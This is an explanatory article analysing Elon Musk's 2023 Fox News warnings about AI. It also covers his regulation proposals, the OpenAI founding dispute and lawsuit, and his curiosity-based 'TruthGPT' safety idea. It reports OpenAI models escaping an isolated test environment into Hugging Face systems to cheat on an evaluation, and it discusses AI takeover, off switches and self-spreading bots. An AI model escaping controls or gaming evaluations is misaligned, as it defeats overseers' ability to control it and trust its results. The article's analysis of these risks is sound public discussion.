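# Elon Musk's April 2023 Fox News interview with Tucker Carlson on the dangers of AI

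## The interview and Musk's warning

On April 17 and 18, 2023, the American cable channel Fox News broadcast a two-part interview in which Elon Musk told the host Tucker Carlson that artificial intelligence (AI) could destroy civilization. Musk called for a government agency to regulate the technology and announced that he would build his own AI. He was then chief executive of the carmaker Tesla, the rocket company SpaceX and the social network Twitter, which he had bought six months earlier for $44 billion. Carlson hosted *Tucker Carlson Tonight*, a conservative opinion show that was then the most-watched programme in cable news.

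Most viewers had first encountered this kind of AI only that winter. In November 2022, OpenAI, a San Francisco company that Musk helped found, released ChatGPT, a chatbot that answers questions in fluent prose and writes essays or computer code on request. In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, a stronger language model (the kind of program that generates a chatbot's text). Later that month the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published the pause letter, whose signatories asked every AI laboratory to halt the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Musk signed it, but no major laboratory stopped. The signatories also wanted independent regulators to ensure that future systems were safe to deploy, according to techyes' *Elon Musk and top AI researchers call for pause*, a copy of a report in The Verge.

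Musk and Carlson taped their conversation on April 13, according to the date on the Associated Press photograph in Fortune's *Elon Musk says he will launch a ChatGPT rival called ‘TruthGPT’* (2023). Fox released a preview clip a day later, and Fox News (2023) announced in a press release that the two broadcasts would both air at 8 p.m. Eastern time. A longer version went to Fox Nation, the company's subscription streaming service.

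AI took up only part of the two-night interview. Musk also talked at length about Twitter. He said advertising had plummeted just after he made his offer to buy the company, and that many of the 80 percent of staff who had left did so voluntarily, National Review reported. UnHerd (2023) highlighted his complaint that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, had spent $400 million on get-out-the-vote campaigns that Musk considered a front for funding the Democrats. Musk also said that US intelligence agencies had had full access to private messages on Twitter. Fox had promised discussion of Tesla and SpaceX too, but Musk did not cover either in detail on the first night, according to a CNBC report reposted by Newsio.

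### The argument for alarm

In the preview clip, which contained his central warning, Musk called AI more dangerous than "mismanaged aircraft design or production maintenance or bad car production", according to Fox News. He said it "has the potential of civilization destruction", a probability that he acknowledged people might consider small but called "non-trivial". Another Fox News article quotes the phrase as "civilizational destruction". Carlson made his own comparison between AI and nuclear weapons while promoting the interview on *Fox & Friends*. Researchers would classify Musk's worst outcome as an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a collapse from which humanity could not recover.

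The comparison with aircraft and cars is more careful than it looks. A badly designed airliner can kill hundreds of people, and a faulty car model can kill people for years. But investigators can find the fault, the regulator can ground the fleet or order a recall, and everyone else carries on. Musk was comparing worst cases, not claiming that AI had already done more harm than bad aircraft, which would have been plainly false in 2023.

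Put in order, his reasoning over the two nights went roughly like this:

1. AI will become much smarter than people.
2. People dominate other animals because they are smarter, so a much smarter AI could take control from people.
3. Once that happens, people may be unable to switch it off.
4. Governments usually regulate an industry only after something terrible has happened.
5. With AI, the terrible thing may be the loss of control itself, and rules written afterwards would come too late.

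Musk cited ChatGPT as evidence that AI will outgrow human intelligence. He said it was "already past the point of what most humans can do", because most people cannot write as well and nobody can write that well that fast, except possibly Shakespeare. Writing is one skill, and Musk was extrapolating from it to digital superintelligence (an AI more capable than humans at nearly every mental task). The direction he predicted has held up well, but his dates have moved later. According to Fortune (2024), he expected in October 2024 that AI would match any human within a year or two and all humans combined about three years after that, which means 2028 or 2029. By July 2026 he was saying "around five years", or about 2031.

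Musk argued by analogy that greater intelligence leads to control. Chimpanzees are stronger and more agile than people, he said, but people are in charge because they are smarter. He said it is very hard to predict what would happen when "something vastly smarter than the smartest person" arrives in silicon. He called that moment the singularity, after the centre of a black hole, because nobody can see what lies beyond it. The Observer-Reporter carried Fox's account of these remarks.

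The analogy supports less than Musk took from it. AI developers design, train and test their systems and decide when to release them, whereas chimpanzees had no such role in the origin of human beings. The analogy also shows only that a smarter creature can end up in control, and Musk gave no reason why an AI would try to. He said of AI being in control, "That's definitely where things are headed." This confident forecast is in tension with his statement that nobody can know what happens after the singularity, although that uncertainty is a good reason for caution.

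Musk explained little of what he claimed about the off switch. The closest he came to describing a mechanism was a passing remark in part two about administrator passwords that "somehow stopped working".

His claim about regulators is the best supported of the five. Congress passed the modern US drug-safety law in 1938, a year after a poisonous medicine killed more than a hundred people, and it created the federal aviation agency in 1958, two years after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon. Musk had been making this point for years. In July 2017, Fortune (2017) reported, he told a meeting of US governors that AI was a rare case for being "proactive in regulation, instead of reactive". Zuckerberg was among those who criticised him for it, and Fortune (2017) reported that August that Musk had replied by calling Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject "limited". On the weekend before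 the Carlson broadcast, Musk wrote on Twitter that he had used his only one-on-one meeting with President Obama to encourage AI regulation.

Musk's conclusion that regulation would come "too late" assumes that the first serious AI disaster will also be the last, which he never defended. If smaller accidents come first, governments can learn from them, as they did from plane crashes. One such accident came to light in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had hacked their way out of an isolated testing environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI, to cheat on an evaluation (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*, 2026). Members of Congress called for more regulation. By then, fear of cyberattacks had already led the Trump administration, which publicly championed deregulation, to improvise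 controls on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Warnings can therefore come before a catastrophe, and officials do react to some of them, but the OpenAI incident also supports Musk's concern because the models got past the controls people had put around them.

Musk gave Carlson no figure for the probability, and his argument relies heavily on the term "non-trivial". The stakes he described are so high that a listener need not agree with him about the odds to want some oversight, which is presumably why he added "however small one may regard that probability". But if any chance above zero is enough, the same reasoning would justify almost any precaution against almost anything, so the argument needs a minimum probability. Musk supplied one in Riyadh in October 2024, when he said that the chance of AI going bad "could be 10% to 20%". That range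 sounds like a hunch, and he has never given a calculation for it. The argument he put to Carlson is good enough to support having a regulator, but it gives little reason to predict that AI will take over.

### Elections

On the second night, Musk described a much more immediate danger. Even if AI has no agency, he said, people will very likely use it "as a tool in elections". If the AI is smart enough, he asked, "are they using the tool or is the tool using them?" He added that things were getting weird fast. *Elon Musk warns of AI's impact on elections, calls for US oversight* (Halon, 2023) gives the exchange in full.

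The two worries depend on different assumptions. An AI propaganda campaign needs only a program that writes persuasive text cheaply and in bulk, which ChatGPT could do in 2023. For propaganda, Musk's remark about how fast it writes matters more than his remark about how well it writes.

Musk's question about who is using whom goes further. Suppose a campaign lets an AI choose which voters to approach, write the messages, watch the responses and adjust. The campaign's staff are still nominally the users, but the AI is making most of the decisions. It can end up in that position without wanting power, because people gradually hand over decisions for convenience. Musk did not spell this out or give an example. On the first night he had sketched a more dramatic version, in which a superintelligent AI steers public opinion towards a destructive conclusion and the public can't tell. The gradual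 version seems a more believable way to lose control, partly because it doesn't require the AI to have a motive. Being able to unplug a system is also not much help while everybody is still happy to use it.

### What he asked the government to do

Musk told Carlson that AI should have government oversight "because it's a danger to the public", as food, drugs and aviation do. He described a sequence:

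- The government forms an agency that "initially seeks insight into AI".
- The agency asks the industry for its opinion.
- It then proposes rules, which the major companies would "probably, hopefully" accept, if only "grudgingly", as PYMNTS reported.

Musk presented himself as someone familiar with the burden of regulation, saying, "It's not fun to be regulated." He said the rules for a production car in the United States alone would fill the room they were sitting in, and that a rocket launch needs approval from perhaps half a dozen federal agencies, plus state ones. He said his companies comply with the rules and mostly agree with them, and he rejected his reputation for defying regulators.

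Musk described a procedure but left open what the rules would require. Starting with insight is still sensible. An aviation regulator can certify a wing because engineers know what loads it must bear and how it fails, and in 2023 nobody had comparable knowledge about a large language model. The drawback is that American rulemaking often takes years, and Musk thought the danger was close. The six months in the pause letter would hardly have covered the first step. Asking companies which rules they would like and then hoping they accept them is also risky.

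Two weeks before the taping, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had written in *Time* that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Musk told Carlson that he was not suggesting blowing up server centres "right now", but that it might be wise for the government to have a way to cut their power in an emergency. If software commands could not stop an AI, he said, "we probably want to have some kind of hardware off switch". He admitted that he had no precise answer.

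Cutting the power works if the AI is in a known building and somebody recognises the danger in time. It does little about an AI that has copied itself elsewhere. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, raised that possibility in September 2026, when he warned that AI models could spread "persistent bots" around the internet that would be almost impossible to control, as Wheatley reported in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (2026). Musk's own chimpanzee argument also weakens the case for a power cut, since an AI that much smarter than its keepers would presumably expect them to try it. The idea is still reasonable as a simple precaution for the systems of the next few years.

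### Warning about AI while building it

Fortune raised the obvious objection within hours of the first broadcast, running the Associated Press story under a headline pointing out that Musk was launching a ChatGPT rival "just weeks after calling for A.I. development to be stalled". He had in fact already founded xAI, the company that would build the rival, in March 2023, the month of the pause letter.

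Musk told Carlson that the world needed a "third option" besides the two leading AI efforts, Google and OpenAI, which was now close to Microsoft. He trusted neither, because he had fallen out with Google's co-founder Larry Page over safety and said that OpenAI was training its AI to lie. He said he would add an AI that seeks the truth, called TruthGPT.

Musk's support for a pause did not strictly contradict his starting an AI company. The pause letter covered systems more powerful than GPT-4, and his company, a few weeks old, had none. Someone can also believe that a race is dangerous and that a careful competitor should join it if it will happen anyway. But a six-month halt for the leaders would have suited a newcomer. Musk had also already acted on much the same careful-competitor argument when he backed OpenAI as a counterweight to Google. He discussed the result in a July 2026 interview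 with The Economist, which CEOInterviews.AI transcribed in part as *Elon Musk on AI* (2026). He said that creating OpenAI, from which Anthropic later split off, had "knock-on effects that accelerated AI, which wasn't really my intention", and that one could be sad about that or "join the club".

That is a different and more candid defence than the one he gave Carlson. In 2023 he argued that a third developer would make the outcome safer, but by 2026 he was mostly saying that staying out would not have helped. He still gives reasons why his company must get to powerful AI before others do, and Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, found one of them "completely incomprehensible". The charge of hypocrisy seems too strong for April 2023, but it is harder to answer the charge that he repeated a plan that had already misfired.

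### From a regulator to rival review

Musk kept to his regulatory plan for well over a year. After a Senate forum on AI in September 2023, he told reporters that the process "starts with insight" and then moves to proposed rules, and that a standalone agency like the aviation regulator was likely at some point, according to Fox Business' *Musk says AI industry needs a ‘referee’*. Fortune's *Elon Musk says AI regulation ‘will be annoying’* (2023) reports that he told the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, that November that regulation "will be annoying" but that "having a referee is a good thing". In August 2024 he backed a California bill to place new obligations on developers of advanced AI. Axios' *Musk is AI policy's giant question mark* (2024) reports that the legislature passed the bill over the industry's opposition, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

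By July 2026 Musk had reversed the order, putting checks by the companies themselves before government action. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed a US-led standards body to test the most advanced models before release, modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under federal supervision. Musk publicly endorsed the idea, according to Webull's *Elon Musk Just Agreed With Google*. In the Economist interview, published on July 23, he said the first step should be for the leading AI companies to hold a call every few weeks on safety and security, and to give one another a week or two of early access to new models. "Competitors can keep each other honest," he said. He wanted this "immediately", and thought even six months a long delay. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that he wanted the government to act only if a company had flagged a problem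 and the developer was not working to fix it.

He said that someone in government without deep technical understanding would find it hard to know whether a model should be released. His 2023 plan addressed this by having an agency spend its first phase learning. The scheme also fits poorly with his earlier comparison to aviation, since nobody proposes that Boeing and Airbus certify each other's aircraft and call in the authorities only when they can't agree. Rival labs have the expertise and a strong incentive to find faults, but they have an equally strong incentive to invent faults that delay a competitor, or to go easy on one another. When a developer ignores a warning, the case goes to the same officials whose judgement Musk doubts, and they have less time to learn. His own company, xAI, was not a member of the Frontier Model Forum, in which six other large companies already share information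 about threats, though not unreleased models.

Musk now sounded more optimistic, though his underlying views had changed less. He still thought it unlikely that humans would be in control in ten years, and still used the comparison with chimpanzees to explain why. He said the risk was "not zero". When the interviewer, Zanny Minton Beddoes, asked whether he stood by his estimate of 10% to 20%, he talked about the heat death of the universe and did not repeat the number. He had previously wanted a hardware off switch, but now said that even if there were a stop button, "we probably shouldn't press it", because he thought abundance for all was the most likely outcome.

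In September 2026, Musk briefly seemed to reverse his position again. At the start of the month, he told a G20 meeting of innovation ministers in North Carolina that new technology should be "default legal" and that heavy rules, above all in the European Union, slow innovation and favour established companies, according to a video summary that SmokingJoe reposted in *Elon Musk Warns Against AI Regulation, Predicts 1 Billion Humanoid Robots* (2026). Then on September 12, Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to improve its models more slowly. Musk responded, "Dario is right", as Brewster reported for Yahoo News in *'Dario is right'* (2026).

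He soon narrowed that, explaining that he agreed with Amodei that the risk is serious but did not accept the whole programme of slowing down and regulating, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克质疑AI巨头自相矛盾* (2026), a Chinese report from The Paper. On September 14, at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles, he widened his July proposal. He said xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the leading Chinese companies should all let competitors test their models before release, without waiting for a new regulator, so that no company is the only judge of its own models. His tone had changed, and he no longer talked of enjoying the ride. Legum's *Is AI safety a smokescreen?* (2026) quotes him as saying, "The danger of AI is very significant at this point."

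Musk also mocked his rivals at the summit for telling the public that their models had a 10% chance of wiping out humanity while asking investors how many shares they wanted. He had given the same odds or worse, and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, was already trading on the Nasdaq. In October, he was still proposing on *The Builders* podcast that rival laboratories check each other's models before release, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Brands Sam Altman 'So Deceptive'* (2026).

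## Musk's account of OpenAI's founding and the break with Larry Page

Musk told Carlson that he trusted neither Google nor OpenAI, and on the first night he explained why by describing how his friendship with Larry Page ended. The two had once been close, and when Musk stayed at Page's house in Palo Alto they would talk about AI safety late into the night. Fortune (2023) quoted Musk's impression that Page "was not taking AI safety seriously enough". Page seemed to want digital superintelligence, "basically a digital god, if you will, as soon as possible", as Futurism quoted Musk. When Musk asked how humanity would be kept safe, Page called him a speciesist, meaning someone who favours their own species over other minds, which Musk said was "the last straw".

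Google had bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in January 2014. Musk told Carlson that the two together had about three quarters of the world's AI talent. So he set out to build Google's opposite. Google was closed and for-profit, so OpenAI would be an open-source nonprofit. He claimed credit for both the name and the concept. He said he then paid too little attention to it, and OpenAI became closed, for-profit and closely allied with Microsoft.

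Some 2023 reports mistakenly called Page a co-founder of OpenAI. He co-founded Google with Sergey Brin, and OpenAI's founders were trying to compete with him.

### The disagreement with Page

"Digital god" is Musk's phrase. When Carlson asked what Page had said, Musk described what Page "seemed" to want. Headlines such as The Christian Post's *Elon Musk says Google co-founder wanted to build AI 'digital god'* presented this impression as Page's stated ambition.

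Page appears never to have given a public account of the quarrel. His known remarks about Musk are warm. Business Insider notes that in 2014 he said he would rather leave his money to Musk than to charity. Max Tegmark, the physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, heard the two men debate at a party and described it in his 2017 book *Life 3.0*. In Tegmark's telling, Page argued that digital life is the natural next step in cosmic evolution and would very probably turn out well if people left it free. Page worried that fear of AI would delay this, and he accused Musk of being speciesist. Tegmark is hardly neutral, since Musk had given his institute $10 million, but he published six years before the Carlson interview and long before any lawsuit, so Musk probably did not invent Page's use of the word.

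The British psychologist Richard Ryder coined the word "speciesism" in 1970, and the philosopher Peter Singer popularized it as a term for discounting an animal's suffering merely because the animal isn't human. Musk told Carlson he thought Page had extended the idea to machines and believed "all consciousness should be treated equally, whether that is digital or biological".

That position is respectable, because silicon hardware would be a poor reason to ignore the interests of a computer that could really suffer or enjoy its existence. But the principle applies only to conscious machines, and nobody knows how to establish whether a machine is conscious. It also gives no reason to hurry. Someone who weighs human and digital minds equally must count the death of every human as an enormous loss, so a believer in Page's principle should want safety work as much as Musk does. If Tegmark heard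 them correctly, Page and Musk actually disagreed about how likely digital minds are to destroy what people care about. Page was confident they wouldn't, and Musk kept asking him why he was confident.

In court in April 2026, Musk gave a much harsher version. He testified that he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page "said that would be fine so long as artificial intelligence survives", according to Reuters' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* (2026). That view does not follow from equal regard for all minds. Page may have said this, in the heat of an argument or in earnest, but no second witness has publicly confirmed the remark.

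Accounts also differ on the date of the quarrel. Musk gave Carlson no date but placed it after Google bought DeepMind. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk puts it at his 2013 birthday party in Napa Valley, before the purchase. The New York Times puts it at his birthday party in July 2015. Roytburg's *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (2026) reports that Musk dated it in court to a 2015 meeting with Page. The two friends may have had the same argument more than once, so the differences don't show that anyone made it up. A 2015 date fits best with what Musk told Carlson.

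Musk told the jury, "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'speciesist'." But in May 2015 Sam Altman, then president of the startup investor Y Combinator, had emailed Musk to ask whether Y Combinator should start a "Manhattan Project for AI" so that someone other than Google would get there first. If Page insulted Musk at the July 2015 party, he did so after Altman had raised the idea. Page's attitude may well have strengthened Musk's resolve, but Altman was also looking for an alternative to Google.

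### Who created OpenAI and who paid for it

In his largest claim about OpenAI's founding, Musk testified, "I came up with the idea, the name, recruited the key people." He said he had also taught them everything he knew and provided all of the initial funding.

The idea of making OpenAI a nonprofit was at least shared. On November 20, 2015, three weeks before OpenAI's launch, Altman sent Musk a plan for a Delaware nonprofit, which he was then calling YC AI. Musk replied that the structure did not seem optimal: "Probably better to have a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit." A C corp is an ordinary American company. Musk accepted the nonprofit, but the exchange, which OpenAI (2024) published during the lawsuit, fits badly with his later accounts. He told CNBC in May 2023 that his intent had been to find the opposite of Google, which "would be an open-source nonprofit", and he testified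 that he could have started OpenAI as a for-profit and "specifically chose not to". Musk does seem to have come up with the name, and OpenAI did not contest this in its posts about the dispute.

Musk's claim about recruiting is stronger. Altman himself called Musk a "talent magnet" for the early OpenAI, as Mollman reported in *Elon Musk is a ‘jerk’ but was a ‘talent magnet’ for OpenAI* (2023). The most important recruit was Ilya Sutskever, a leading researcher at Google, whom Page and Brin repeatedly tried to keep. Musk testified that after Sutskever's recruitment, "Larry Page refused to speak to me ever again." But he had told Carlson that the insult was the last straw. Both accounts can be true if Musk lost faith in Page over safety but it was Page who ended the friendship, over the loss of Sutskever.

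Musk gave no source for his figure of three quarters of AI talent. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that he went further in court, saying Google had had all the money, computers and talent. "All" is an exaggeration, since Facebook also had a large laboratory and OpenAI hired good people within months. His claim about computers was better supported. In a July 2017 email to Musk, Sutskever estimated that Google's main AI group had about 100,000 graphics processors, the chips used to train AI, and Facebook's laboratory had 15,000 to 20,000, while OpenAI had 600.

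The sum Musk gave has shrunk with each telling:

- In March 2023, a month before the Carlson interview, he wrote on Twitter that he had donated about $100 million.
- In May 2023 he told CNBC it was something like $50 million.
- In March 2024 OpenAI (2024) put his total at less than $45 million, and that of other donors at more than $90 million.
- In April 2026 he testified, "In strict monetary terms, I contributed $38 million," as Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* records.

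He had also pushed his co-founders to announce a $1 billion commitment in 2015, promising in an email to "cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide". He gave far less than that, but he was the main donor at the start. At a November 2017 meeting, Musk apparently complained that he hadn't expected to supply 70% of the cash, according to notes by co-founder Greg Brockman that OpenAI itself published. Musk also said in court that OpenAI had depended on his connections with the heads of Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia, which may be why he added "in strict monetary terms".

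### Musk's own plan for a for-profit

When Musk complained to Carlson that OpenAI had become for-profit, he did not mention that he had tried to make it for-profit himself. By early 2017, OpenAI's leaders had concluded that they would need billions of dollars for computing, far more than they expected to raise in donations. In a message sent after a meeting with Musk that July, Brockman wrote that Musk had said a nonprofit was definitely the right structure early on but "may not be the right one now".

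They negotiated that September. Shivon Zilis, Musk's liaison to OpenAI, told Brockman that Musk sounded "fairly non-negotiable" about owning 50 to 60 percent of the new company. Musk also wanted to be chief executive. He wrote to Sutskever that he "would unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly", and described a board of perhaps sixteen people on which his influence would eventually fall to 25 percent. On September 15 his wealth manager registered Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose.

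Sutskever and Brockman came close to agreeing. Then, on September 20, they wrote to Musk that his structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", or artificial general intelligence, the human-level system they hoped to build. They reminded him that OpenAI existed to prevent an AI dictatorship, including the one he feared from Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, and said it made no sense to create a structure in which he could become a dictator. Musk replied that he had had enough. He wrote that they could either do something on their own or "continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit", and that he would stop funding them until they committed to stay.

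OpenAI was a party to the lawsuit and chose which documents to post, so its commentary deserves some suspicion. The emails are harder to dismiss, because Musk wrote many of them and ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* gives much the same account of the power struggle from the court record. Musk did support a for-profit arm and did seek control of it.

His lawyers had a better argument about what his co-founders did next. They quoted Brockman's private journal from November 2017, where he wrote that "it'd be wrong to steal the non-profit from him" and that converting it without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt". He also predicted that Musk's story would "correctly" be that they had not been honest with him about still wanting a for-profit. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) responds with longer extracts and says that Brockman was weighing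 whether to accept Musk's demand for a commitment to the nonprofit, thought it would be deceptive to accept and convert later, and so never accepted. This reading is plausible for most of the entry but explains the word "correctly" less well. OpenAI also did set up a for-profit without Musk sixteen months later, though by then he had left of his own accord.

The same post also weakens Musk's case. His court filing had quoted him as insisting, on a September 2017 call, that OpenAI remain an "essentially philanthropic endeavor". In the fuller notes of the call, he was asking how to move from a nonprofit to a company that would be essentially philanthropic, and said the nonprofit "should still exist in some form". At trial he put his objection differently, testifying that a for-profit could help the nonprofit but "can't become the main thing", according to Bloomberg Tax's *Musk Recounts Losing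 Trust in Motives of OpenAI’s Other Leaders* (2026). That principle is coherent and a reasonable criticism of OpenAI today, but it is hard to find in what he proposed in 2017.

Musk's complaint about secrecy has a similar problem. Within weeks of OpenAI's launch, Sutskever wrote to him that it would make sense to be "less open" as they got closer to building AI and that it was "totally OK to not share the science", and Musk answered "Yup."

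### Why Musk left

Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018. OpenAI said at the time that his departure would avoid a future conflict of interest with Tesla, which was developing AI for its cars. He told Carlson only that he had taken his eye off the ball. In court, he described losing trust in co-founders who, he said, wanted to "get rich".

OpenAI says Musk left because he could not have control and thought the organisation would fail without him. After the September talks collapsed, he proposed merging OpenAI into Tesla, and the others refused. On January 31, 2018, he wrote that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google" and that he could see only two remedies, a major expansion of OpenAI or of Tesla's own AI work. OpenAI also says that he gave it zero chance of success when he left. But he wrote the email it published with that figure ten months later, in December 2018,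 and he put the chance at 0% "without a dramatic change in execution and resources".

Even with that correction, the emails support OpenAI's version better than the one Musk gave Carlson. Musk was paying close attention, lost an argument about control, and then backed his own venture instead. His doubts about his co-founders' motives may also have been sincere, since by September 2017 he was worried that he was "essentially providing free funding" for their startup.

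OpenAI raised the money in a way Musk had thought impossible, through a for-profit arm, created in March 2019, that capped investors' returns and answered to the nonprofit's board. OpenAI had sent Musk the announcement in advance, and he asked only that it make clear he had no financial interest. Microsoft became the main investor. When Musk learned in late 2022 of a further $10 billion from Microsoft, he texted Altman that it was a "bait and switch". Altman replied, "I agree this feels bad," and offered him stock, which Musk told the jury "felt like a bribe". Altman's full message shows that he was renewing an offer Musk had turned down years before.

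Musk's description of OpenAI to Carlson in 2023 was mostly accurate. OpenAI had stopped publishing the details of its best models, ran a for-profit business and depended on Microsoft's money and computers. But the nonprofit was still formally in charge, and it remains so after an October 2025 restructuring that turned the business into a public benefit corporation. OpenAI valued the nonprofit's stake at about $130 billion in January 2026.

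### The lawsuit and the 2026 trial

Musk first sued OpenAI in a California state court in February 2024, then brought a federal case that August. He accused Altman and Brockman of betraying a charity to enrich themselves, and Microsoft of helping them.

Carlson asked Altman about Musk in September 2025, on the show he had started after leaving Fox. "For a long time, I looked up to him as an incredible hero," Altman said, adding, "I have different feelings now." He was grateful for much of what Musk had done but did not admire some of his traits, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Reflects on Changing Views of Elon Musk* (2025). TelecomLive's *Elon Musk helped us start OpenAI…* reports that Altman acknowledged Musk's help in starting OpenAI and said Musk now ran "a kind of clone" of it, referring to xAI.

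In January 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers said a jury would have to decide whether Altman had promised Musk that OpenAI would never convert to a for-profit, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Won’t Shake Musk’s Fraud Suit Ahead of Trial, Judge Says* (2026). The trial opened in Oakland in late April. Musk wanted up to $134 billion in damages, the removal of Altman and Brockman, and a reversal of the restructuring.

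Musk was the first witness and testified for more than seven hours over three days. He argued that the only way to stop AI from "killing us all" was to keep it away from people trying to make money from it, then acknowledged that xAI was a for-profit company, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). Altman testified two weeks later and rejected the accusation of stealing a charity. "It feels difficult to even wrap my head around that framing," he said, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). He argued that OpenAI could not have raised enough money any other way.

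On May 18, 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, so the decision belonged to Judge Gonzalez Rogers, who accepted the finding the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence to support the jury's finding" (Michigan Public, 2026).

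OpenAI argued that Musk had sued too late because any harm to him had happened before the legal cutoff dates. The American Bazaar gives these as August 5, 2021, for the first claim, August 5, 2022, for the second and November 14, 2021, for the third. Musk was already unhappy with OpenAI in September 2020, when he wrote on Twitter that it was "essentially captured by Microsoft". He made the same complaint to Carlson two and a half years later.

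The jurors answered only the questions about timing, as the verdict form published by The Decoder (2026) shows. They did not decide whether Altman and Brockman had broken a promise or wrongly enriched themselves. According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, they also did not reach either the claim against Microsoft or OpenAI's defence that Musk had acted improperly by trying to hire away its staff for a rival. Musk wrote afterwards that there was "no question" Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity and that the only question was when. No court has ruled on that accusation.

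The Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* reported that Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, because the ruling set "a precedent to loot charities". Fortune (2026) reported that the judge suggested an appeal would be difficult because the date the time limit ran out was a question of fact. Appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact.

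In a separate case, Musk's companies accuse OpenAI of conspiring with Apple to monopolise the chatbot market. Apple settled in September 2026, and a jury in Fort Worth, Texas, is due to hear the claims against OpenAI in March 2027, according to 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on Reuters.

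## TruthGPT and the claim that a truth-seeking AI is safer

Musk told Carlson that he was starting late but would try to give the world a "third option". Fox News quoted him describing "TruthGPT, or a maximum truth-seeking AI", meaning one whose main aim is to understand the universe. He thought this "might be the best path to safety" because such an AI would be unlikely to annihilate humans, as "we are an interesting part of the universe".

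According to Fortune, he also worried that ChatGPT "is being trained to be politically correct", which he regarded as another way of being untruthful. Fox News put the charge more strongly, reporting in its own words that left-wing experts train chatbots to lie.

Musk ran these two separate arguments together. His safety argument is about what an AI tries to learn, and his political argument is about what it tells people. An AI could try to understand the universe and still deceive people, much as a spy lies to others while seeking the truth. An honest chatbot, meanwhile, need not be curious. So even if Musk was right about ChatGPT's politics, correcting them would not give a superintelligence a reason to spare people.

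### The argument from curiosity

Musk explained the safety argument more fully in July 2023, in a live audio discussion on Twitter. He said a "maximally curious" AI would favour humanity because humanity is "much more interesting than not", just as Earth is more interesting than Mars. He was modest about it, calling it "the best thing I can come up with". Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, quoted the remarks and replied to them within days in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). The argument has roughly these steps:

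1. Developers can train an AI to care above all about understanding the universe.
2. That AI will find humans interesting.
3. An AI that finds something interesting will not destroy it.
4. So the AI is unlikely to destroy humanity.

The second step is partly plausible. People are harder to predict than rocks, and a mind trying to understand everything would presumably want to understand them too. But Musk compared only a planet with people and a planet without them, and a superintelligence would have more options. It could fill the Earth with telescopes and particle accelerators, or with some new creature it found more puzzling than people. For the argument to hold, it would have to find humans more interesting than anything else it could use the same land and energy for.

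The third step is the weakest. Alexander pointed out that many scientists are curious about fruit flies and that "this rarely ends well for the fruit flies". Similarly, virologists still find smallpox interesting, but governments keep the research samples in two guarded laboratories, and nobody wants the disease back in circulation.

To illustrate the problem with invented numbers, suppose a purely curious AI could learn 100 units of information by studying all eight billion people, and 99 units by studying ten thousand of them. Studying everyone else would add only one unit. If the AI could learn two units by turning their farms and cities into laboratories, it would do that and keep only the ten thousand. Musk's conclusion would technically hold, since the AI would not have annihilated humanity.

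Someone defending Musk could reply that ten thousand people could not produce the science, music, wars and fashions that eight billion do, and that much of what is interesting about humans may depend on there being so many of them. A careful researcher would also avoid destroying a unique source of evidence before knowing what it contains. This is the best argument for the plan, and it gives a curious AI some reason to delay. But that reason weakens as the AI learns more, and it doesn't require people to be happy or free. Researchers usually learn more from experiments than from observation. Alexander imagined an AI letting half of humanity flourish while the other half suffered as a control group. He also noted that scientists have sometimes built colonies of contented rats to see what would happen, then returned to less pleasant experiments.

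The argument leaves out affection. People who protect elephants are often curious about them, but they also care what happens to the elephants, and would still care even if they had nothing left to learn. Musk seems to have felt that something was missing. In a November 2025 podcast with the Indian investor Nikhil Kamath, he listed truth, beauty and curiosity as the things an AI should value. Beauty may give an AI another reason to keep people around, but not necessarily to care about their welfare, just as a collector can admire butterflies and still pin them.

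### Whether anyone could build it

The first step raises a problem for every AI company, which is that developers cannot write a goal into a large model like a line of code. They reward some behaviour and penalise other behaviour, and the model ends up with whatever tendencies produced the rewarded behaviour, which may not be the ones the developers intended.

Alexander gave the example of an AI that is rewarded for every action that looks curious and learns to maximise its knowledge of where every atom in the solar system is. During training it behaves well, finding lost Mayan cities and sending probes to Neptune's moons. Once it is powerful enough, it might empty the solar system, because it would then know everything about what was there. He said this problem was no worse for xAI than for anyone else, but that Musk's strategy would make it harder to solve in practice, partly because a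 curious AI asked to help with safety research might prefer to study insects. He also suspected that the results would be unusually nasty if developers aimed for curiosity and narrowly missed.

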